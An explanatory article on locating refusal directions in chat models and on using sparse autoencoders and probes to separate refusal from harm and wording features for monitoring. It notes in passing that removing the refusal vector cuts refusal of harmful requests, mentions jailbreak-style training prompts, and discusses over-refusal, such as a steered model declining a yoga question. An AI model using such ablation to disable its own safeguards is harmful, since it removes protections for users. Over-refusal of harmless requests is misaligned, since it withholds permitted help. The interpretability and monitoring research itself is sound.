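# Using Sparse Autoencoders to Separate Features Before Searching for a Refusal Direction

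## What a refusal direction is and why it mixes several features

Chat assistants decline some requests. Developers train this behavior into a language model after it has learned to predict text, using example replies and human ratings. The training is imperfect, so models sometimes comply with requests they should decline and sometimes refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Observing refusal as it forms inside the model, before any words come out, would help researchers understand or monitor it. In 2024, researchers found that one vector, a list of numbers that marks a direction in the model's internal state, captures much of this behavior. Such a vector is called a refusal direction, and adding or removing it changes how often the model refuses.

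The usual way to find a refusal direction is to compare the model's internal state on harmful prompts with its state on harmless prompts. These prompts differ in many ways besides whether the model refuses them, so the resulting direction also reflects those other differences. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the internal state into many candidate features, can help separate these differences before the search begins.

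### The residual stream and its directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that update a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, an activation is a list of 2,048 numbers; in large models it can have tens of thousands. Attention, one of the two operations in each layer, copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can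 carry information about the whole request.

No single entry in the list need mean anything. Since the layers read and write through linear maps, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the maps to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of entries. The working assumption is that a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the coming output that the model represents, corresponds to a direction, and that an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of these:

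x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) uses this form for activations but leaves open whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description.

If a model had only as many features as dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others and be read without interference. Models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n vectors at exact right angles, but the number of vectors at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at exact right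 angles. In one experiment, networks were trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Packing more features than dimensions into a network is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too. In a more recent toy model, from *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the feature vectors can be orthogonal as long as the number of represented features is at or below the width of the network. Above that, they have to overlap. These toy models are tiny networks with artificial data, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors were unsure how far their results carry over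 to real models.

### Finding the direction

The standard method is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, average within each set, and subtract:

r = mean(x on harmful prompts) − mean(x on harmless prompts)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 prompts of each kind and computed r at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. These tokens are useful because they are the same whatever the user wrote and come just before the model begins its answer. *COSMIC* (2025), a later method for locating such directions, also uses them because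 they carry less of the prompt's subject matter, although attention can still copy some of it there.

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind by how much it changed the probability that the reply would begin like a refusal. They rejected candidates that disturbed the model's output on harmless prompts, and those from the last layers, where a vector may represent little more than the first word of an apology. Adding the selected vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions they ordinarily answer. Removing it reduced refusal of harmful requests across the 13 models.

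The vector influences behaviour, but that does not establish what it represents. Arditi and colleagues note that "refusal direction" is a functional label and that the vector could equally represent "harm" or "danger". In one of their examples, Gemma 7B, with the vector added, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. We would expect this response if the vector represented harm as well as refusal, though a model that has learned to justify refusals by citing danger might give the same response even if the vector represented only refusal.

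### How other features get into the average

Putting the weighted sum into the formula for r shows where the trouble comes from. The constant b cancels, and what remains is

r ≈ Σ (average fᵢ on harmful prompts − average fᵢ on harmless prompts) dᵢ

The method's great strength is that it removes features with the same average in both sets. It keeps every other feature, weighted by the size of the difference in averages, even if that feature has nothing to do with refusing.

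Take an invented case with two dimensions and two features. Harm points along (1, 0) and refusal along (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap, as superposition would lead one to expect. (Treating them as two features at all has some support: *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.) Suppose harmful prompts carry harm at strength 2 and refusal at strength 1, and harmless prompts carry neither. Then

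r = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. The "refusal direction" r has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with harm and about 0.81 with refusal, so it aligns more closely with harm than with refusal.

The mixing comes from the prompts, which always bring harm and refusal together, and not from the overlap between the two features. If refusal had pointed along (0, 1), at a right angle to harm, r would have been (2, 1), which still includes harm, and its cosine with refusal would have fallen to 0.45. Overlap causes another problem when we use a direction to read the model's state. The table gives the scores of four kinds of prompt along r (scaled to length 1) and along the true refusal feature.

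| Prompt and outcome | Activation | Score along r | Score along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.72 | 2.20 |
| Harmful, answered | (2, 0) | 1.91 | 1.20 |
| Harmless, refused | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A monitor could score activations along r and report a refusal above 1.36, the point halfway between the two training groups. It would then report a refusal when the model had answered a harmful request, and it would miss the over-refusal. Scoring along the true refusal feature does not fix the ranking, because harm also adds to that score. The direction (0, 1) works here, since it scores 0.8 whenever refusal is present and 0 whenever it is absent, but finding it requires knowing the direction of the harm feature.

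The prompts in the two middle rows would expose the problem, but researchers tend to leave them out. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula on newer models, and discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse before taking the averages. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test prompts in a similar way, and also dropped harmless prompts that the model was likely to refuse. This filtering is sensible because a harmful prompt that the model answers provides little information about refusal. But it also makes harm and refusal coincide almost perfectly in the data, so averaging cannot separate them.

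Harm is the most obvious feature that gets mixed into r along with refusal, but it isn't the only one. The harmful prompts in the 2024 study came from collections that researchers had written to test safety training, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions that includes grammar exercises and a request for a Memorial Day speech. The two sets also differ in topic and phrasing. If one set has longer prompts on average, any feature that tracks length gets into r in the same way.

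Wang, Wang and their co-authors translated the prompts into 13 other languages and found roughly parallel refusal vectors across languages, so the vector cannot depend much on particular English words. But translation preserves the topic, harm and general form of a request, so the vector could still mix these. Harmful-sounding wording also has its own effect on refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured the average shift in activations that harm-worded text produces, then added that shift while eight models processed text without such wording. Refusal rates rose by 0.04 to 0.39, depending on the model, while random directions of the same size changed them by at most 0.02. A vector that partly represents alarming wording will therefore still induce refusal when added, which makes the mixing harder to detect by experiment.

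### Raw probes face the same problem

The main alternative to subtracting averages is a raw probe, a linear classifier that researchers train directly on activations. For an activation x, it computes a score w·x + c, where training sets the weights w and the constant c so that the score is positive for one group of prompts and negative for the other. The weights also define a direction, which can differ from the difference-in-means direction. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the two directions on factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B either declined or got wrong, and found an angle of 63° between them. Difference-in-means joins the centres of the two groups and ignores how widely each group spreads. In Kazei's data, the wrong answers spread widely along roughly the same line, so a question's position on that line was a poor guide to its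 group, and training gave the probe a different direction.

A probe can therefore separate individual cases better, but it will still use whatever separates the training sets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in models of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on harmful prompts from unfamiliar ones. In one case it fell from 99.4% to zero, because a probe on Gemma-3-27b-it labelled every prompt in the new set harmless. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

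The same team then rewrote harmful prompts to make their content innocent while keeping the grammar and length the same. The probes still labelled most of them harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When the team paraphrased the innocent versions to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned the form of the requests. They had also learned vocabulary, since they labelled 40% to 80% of harmless questions with violent-sounding words, such as how to kill a computer process, as harmful. These probes targeted harm rather than refusal, and in the main experiments they read the last layer. But the prompts came from the kind of datasets that refusal studies use, including AdvBench, which Arditi and colleagues also used as a source of harmful prompts.

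### Refusing and not knowing

A model may refuse because a request is harmful or because it does not know the answer, and the literature often studies both kinds of refusal with the same tools. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues build a taxonomy of 16 refusal categories around this contrast. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues use the term "knowledge refusal" for cases where the model explains that it lacks information or database access. Finer divisions also matter, since Joad, Hawasly and colleagues find different directions for different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026).

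Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but a model that lacks information may well begin with the same words as one declining a harmful request. The causes inside the model can be quite different. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 that track whether the model recognises the name of a basketball player, film, city or song. When they added the direction for unrecognised names to the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. This is also a refusal direction by the functional definition, though it has no evident connection with harm.

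Contrasting known and unknown answers can also pick up unrelated features. Of the 784 questions in Kazei's benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions of that type name a year, so a probe could score well by detecting a recent date. Kazei therefore also trained classifiers on features of the prompt alone, such as its words, length and domain, and measured how much the activation probe improved on the best of them. The improvement was 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, within the noise, though a refusal probe on two other question sets beat the same kind of baseline by 18 to 25 points.

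## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into candidate features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from ordinary text, often a billion tokens or more, without first sorting prompts into two groups as difference-in-means and raw probes require. The SAE is trained only to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. If each activation is a sum of a few features, the directions that rebuild activations best should lie close to the directions of those features. Harm and refusal would then appear as separate directions before anyone starts looking for refusal.

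### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one unit of the SAE. The encoder multiplies the row by x entry by entry, sums the products and adds the unit's constant from b_enc. The function f then sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call what the SAE learns "latents" to distinguish it from the features the language model is supposed to represent. A latent is active when its value in z is above zero.

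The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with learned directions in place of the unknown ones. The full set of decoder directions is called the dictionary, and it contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs with about 32,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

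The reconstruction is never perfect. The leftover error, x − x̂, contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and a search through the latents cannot find a feature that ended up there. Training tries to keep this error small while using few latents, by minimising

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The penalty S(z) grows as more latents become active or as their values rise, and λ controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

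The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows both layers at work. Harm points along (1, 0) and refusal along (0.6, 0.8), and a refused harmful prompt has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Suppose training has found these two decoder directions, along with the encoder rows (1, −0.75) for harm and (0, 1.25) for refusal, and that both constants are zero. Then

harm = 1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2

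refusal = 0 × 2.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), with no error. The refusal latent also handles the two cases that defeated difference-in-means. It reads 0 when the model answers a harmful request, at (2, 0), and 1 when the model refuses a harmless one, at (0.6, 0.8).

This works because the refusal row points along (0, 1), the direction unaffected by harm in the previous section, and not along refusal itself. Nobody has to know the direction of harm in advance, because training penalizes reconstruction error. A refusal latent that also responded to harm would increase that error by making the decoder add a vector that does not belong.

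### What superposition costs

Two features fit into two dimensions without trouble. A third feature, say a request for a poem, might point along (−0.6, 0.8). When only this feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (−0.6, 0.8). The harm row gives −1.2, which f sets to zero, but the refusal row gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the refusal latent fires at full strength on a prompt that has nothing to do with refusal.

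Adding a third latent to the dictionary does not solve this. A refusal row that responds to neither of the other features would have to be at right angles to both, and in a plane only the zero vector is. The best available row is a compromise such as (0.4, 0.95), which responds most strongly to refusal but also somewhat to the other two features. A threshold can then remove the weaker responses. The table compares three choices of f for this row: ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero; ReLU after subtracting 0.9; and JumpReLU, which sets everything up to 0.9 to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

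| Features present | Row times activation | ReLU | ReLU after subtracting 0.9 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Third feature at 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm at 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm at 2, refusal at 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Plain ReLU produces false positives. Subtracting a constant removes them but reduces a true value of 1 to 0.1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses the same comparison to motivate JumpReLU, which decides whether a latent is active separately from estimating how strongly. But JumpReLU still gives 1.8 in the last row, where the true value is 1. A threshold only prevents false positives while the interference stays below it, so JumpReLU would report refusal for harm at strength 3. It would also miss refusal at strength 0.8.

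Real activations have more dimensions. Suppose features have random directions in 2,048 dimensions, and a latent's encoder row is its own feature's direction. Two such directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their interference mostly cancels and typically comes to about 0.16, which a threshold can separate from a true reading of 1. If 32,000 were active at once, the interference would be about 4, and no threshold would help.

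### Why sparsity should separate features

Sparsity also resolves a second ambiguity. In the example, refusal at strength 1 gives the same activation as the third feature at strength 1 plus harm at strength 1.2, since (−0.6, 0.8) + 1.2 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8). Both combinations reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a penalty on active latents favours the first because it uses one latent instead of two.

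Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, relies on the same reasoning. Recovery is impossible in general, but it can succeed if nearly all the entries in the long list are zero. Bricken and colleagues point out that solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable, and that older methods approximate the solution with a fresh search for every activation. They chose the weaker one-pass encoder partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot access.

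All this assumes that few features are active at once. In two dimensions, even two active features are too many, because (2.6, 0.8) could be either harm at 2 plus refusal at 1 or harm at 3.2 plus the third feature at 1, and both combinations use two latents.

Whether an SAE separates two features also depends on how often they occur apart in the training data. Suppose harm and refusal always occurred together at strengths 2 and 1. A single latent pointing along (2.6, 0.8) could then rebuild every such activation with a value of 2.72, whereas separate latents would need two values summing to 3. The penalty would favour the single latent, and its direction would be the difference-in-means vector again. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this for colours and shapes: an SAE can learn "red triangle" as one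 latent even if the model treats red and triangle separately. So an SAE can only separate harm from refusal if its training text includes enough harm without refusal, and some refusal without harm. General text probably includes plenty of harm without refusal, since descriptions of dangerous things are common and most of them contain no request to refuse.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that several SAE designs missed most of the known features in synthetic data, even though the data fit the assumption exactly.

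### Five ways to enforce sparsity

The first SAEs for language models used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the values in z. They didn't penalize the number of active latents directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every value in z and doubling every decoder direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing x̂ or making z any sparser. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

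The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents' values. If a single latent with value z represents a feature of strength s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a refusal feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.8. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested for shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept a trained SAE's decoder and choice of active latents fixed, then searched for latent values that reconstructed the activation better. In ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average, as shrinkage would predict.

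TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the k largest values for each activation and set the rest to zero, so the developer chooses the number of active latents directly and nothing pushes their values down. However, every token gets k latents, regardless of how much information it carries. TopK training also tends to leave many latents dead, meaning that they never fire. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

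*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which applies the budget to a whole batch. For n activations, it keeps the n × k largest values, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number of active latents per token ranged from one, mostly on the marker that opens a text, to more than 80. After training, the method replaces the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, so that a latent's value doesn't depend on which other prompts are in the batch.

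JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, and their penalty counts active latents directly. Because the thresholds receive no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would change if a threshold moved slightly, using the activations in a narrow window around it. Developers cannot set the number of active latents directly, so they have to tune the penalty weight λ to reach it. McDougall and colleagues made this easier with a penalty that pulls the average number towards a chosen target. Once trained, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared threshold, so the two differ mainly in how they are trained.

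Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction task and can use any of these functions. They address absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one is available. In a small model trained on children's stories, for example, a latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate latent for that name. This uses one fewer active latent, but the general latent no longer covers every case. A general refusal latent could fail in the same way on any topic that had its own refusal latent. The Matryoshka loss adds up the errors from reconstructing the activation with only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The early latents have to stay general because the smaller reconstructions can't use later latents to represent what the early ones miss.

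In a test on first letters of words, using Gemma 2 2B and an average of 40 active latents, the nested loss reduced the absorption rate from 0.49, for BatchTopK, to 0.05. Reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even with the nested loss, different runs or sparsity levels may not yield the same useful latents.

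The best design for reconstruction depends on the model and the measure. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK for the same number of active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but in most settings its reconstructions degraded the model's predictions more. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical tasks. For work on refusal, latents that fail to fire because of absorption are probably a bigger concern than small differences in reconstruction accuracy.

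### Measuring an SAE

L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. The suite that McDougall and colleagues released has L0 targets from 10 to 150. A lower L0 leaves fewer latents to inspect but usually results in a larger reconstruction error.

Explained variance measures that error against the simplest possible guess, which is to predict the average activation every time:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − average x‖²)

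Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than using the average activation. For two SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 77% at an L0 of 38 and 81% at an L0 of 76. Doubling the number of active latents added only four points and left almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. The score depends mostly on large components, so it could barely drop when an SAE loses a feature that contributes little to the activation's length, even if later layers depend on that feature.

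Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers replace x with x̂, let the remaining layers run, and record the language-modelling loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. They compare it with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

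If the loss is 2.0 with the original activation, 12.0 with zeros and 2.2 with x̂, the result is 98%. Even a poor reconstruction can score high on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

Partly for this reason, some researchers report the plain increase in loss instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally made the increase in loss smaller. The extra latents evidently captured little additional variance, but the model used it in its predictions. Explained variance and the increase in loss are both averages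 over ordinary text, where refusals are rare, so an SAE could score well on both and still lose much of what the model uses to refuse.

### How latents get their labels

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages where the latent is most active. If these are all apologies from an assistant, "apology" is a reasonable first guess.

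A second clue is which tokens a latent makes more likely. These can be estimated by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer, where this calculation is nearly exact. In a deeper model, later layers can transform the direction before it reaches the output, so a latent in a middle layer might cause a refusal without directly promoting "sorry".

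Because an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active, and researchers score the description by how accurate those predictions are. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the latents of many open SAEs.

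A label based on a latent's strongest examples may not describe what the latent does at lower values. When Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, 98% of the tokens were Arabic when it was strongly active, but only 25% were when it was barely active. The latent also missed some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired instead. The label will therefore mislead anyone who counts every value above zero as a detection or expects one latent to cover a whole concept. Weak activations may matter particularly for monitoring refusal, since the reading is most useful on borderline requests.

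Automated labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where the description "stop" received a high score. The score was high because the description covered the cases where the unit fired, and it dropped very little for also covering many where the unit did not. Similarly, a latent that fires only when an assistant declines to give medical advice might be labeled "refusal".

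An SAE can get a high automated interpretability score without a well-trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some of the weights kept at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 85% for ordinary SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related result.

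A label based on passages describes when a latent fires, but not how the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic latent's effect by setting it to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A latent labelled "refusal" needs the same kind of test, because the passages behind the label could just as well be news reports in which officials decline to comment.

### From a one-layer model to open suites

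The method dates from the 1990s, when researchers in signal processing and neuroscience represented images as sparse sums of elements from a large dictionary and then learned the dictionary from the images. Bricken and colleagues brought it to wide attention in interpretability in 2023, at about the same time as a separate team led by Hoagy Cunningham. Bricken's team used a single-layer transformer and decomposed the activations of its 512 neurons, rather than its residual stream, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

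Within a year, researchers were training SAEs on frontier models. In 2024, Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were alive, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Outside researchers could not run either model, and few could afford to train many SAEs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of these were for base models, which have had no chat training and so have not been trained to refuse.

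The 2025 suite by McDougall and colleagues covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs use Matryoshka training and have dictionaries of up to about a million latents. Each SAE for a base model has a counterpart adapted to the chat version using replies that the chat model generated. By then, the team had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Development continued elsewhere. In 2026, *Qwen-Scope* added SAEs for seven Qwen models, six of them base models, and He and colleagues trained theirs on the chat versions of Qwen3.

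## Deciding between a sparse autoencoder and a raw probe

Anyone studying refusal in a popular open model can probably download an SAE for it, but finding a refusal direction does not require one. A raw probe needs only labelled prompts and little compute. Since 2025, several teams have compared raw probes with SAE probes, linear classifiers that take SAE latent values as input. Raw probes have usually been at least as accurate. SAEs have been more useful for finding out what a model or a dataset contains.

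### What each tool offers

An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, whereas a raw probe detects only the distinction marked in its labels. A researcher who does not suspect that a model refuses medical and legal questions for different reasons will never train a probe to tell them apart, but might notice that an SAE has a separate latent for each.

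Researchers can also inspect latents one at a time. A raw probe on Qwen3-1.7B is a list of 2,048 weights that mean little individually. An SAE probe might have 16 weights, each for a latent with a label and example passages. If one of the largest weights is for a question mark latent, the classifier is probably relying on punctuation. Some researchers also expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set.

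A raw probe uses the whole activation, including whatever ends up in the SAE's reconstruction error. It also learns its direction for the specific question, while an SAE learns its directions from ordinary text. An SAE computes every latent from the activation, so it can only make existing information easier to use. It does this by giving the classifier fewer inputs to choose from, and the latents' thresholds let the classifier draw distinctions that a single weighted sum of the raw activation cannot.

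### Accuracy on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they ranked latents by how much their average value differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The baselines used raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

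With this many methods, some will do well on a test set by luck. The team therefore chose methods before seeing the test data, as a practitioner has to. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

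With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, so the validation scores used to choose them must have overstated how well they performed.

The team expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these settings, although the selection procedure sometimes chose them for as many as 40 datasets.

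SAE probes also did worse than expected on unfamiliar data. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A refusal latent could similarly miss refusals in other languages, even though difference-in-means gives roughly parallel refusal vectors across languages.

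Reading the latents did expose problems in the data. One latent that was good at telling human writing from ChatGPT's fired mostly on full stops, and the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop while the human ones ended in a space. But the team could find the same flaw without an SAE, by running a raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it scored punctuation highest. The SAE's advantage here was convenience, since example passages for its latents were already online.

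In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE latent often fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but contained errors. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only this latent was right more often than a raw probe trained on the faulty labels. A raw probe can learn systematic errors in its labels, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels. This could matter for refusal, where researchers often label replies by searching for stock phrases.

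### Detecting harmful intent

In the test closest to refusal, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes in 2025 to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model answered it, so the probes' target was harm rather than refusal. Some harmful training prompts included text designed to get past the model's safety training. The team turned other harmful prompts into innocuous examples by asking only how many words they contained. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the team used other collections of prompts, including harmless ones that models often refuse, and new alterations of both kinds.

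The raw probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the set of unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it, but did distinctly worse than the raw probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To find where information was lost, the team trained raw probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE lost information that mattered mostly outside the training distribution. Synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues make such losses plausible, since three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

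An AUC of 0.999 seems inconsistent with the study described earlier, in which raw probes for harm failed on unfamiliar datasets, but the training data differed. Smith and colleagues included harmless prompts with harmful wording, which makes wording a less reliable cue. They also used an SAE to clean the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. If they hadn't corrected this, the raw probe might also have learned to rely on question marks.

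The choice of measure also matters, because AUC depends only on how prompts are ranked. If every harmful prompt scores 0.2 and every harmless one scores 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 will classify them all as harmless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that raw probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

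SAE probes can also learn shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, tested SAE latents from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B and found that they picked up peculiarities of the datasets.

### Long conversations and rare examples

SAE probes did better in an OpenAI study by Tillman and Mossing (2025), *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probe used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. It beat a raw probe on the last token in most of the tasks when the test data resembled the training data. It did worse on film reviews when labels were scarce, probably because the model had already gathered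 the sentiment at the last token.

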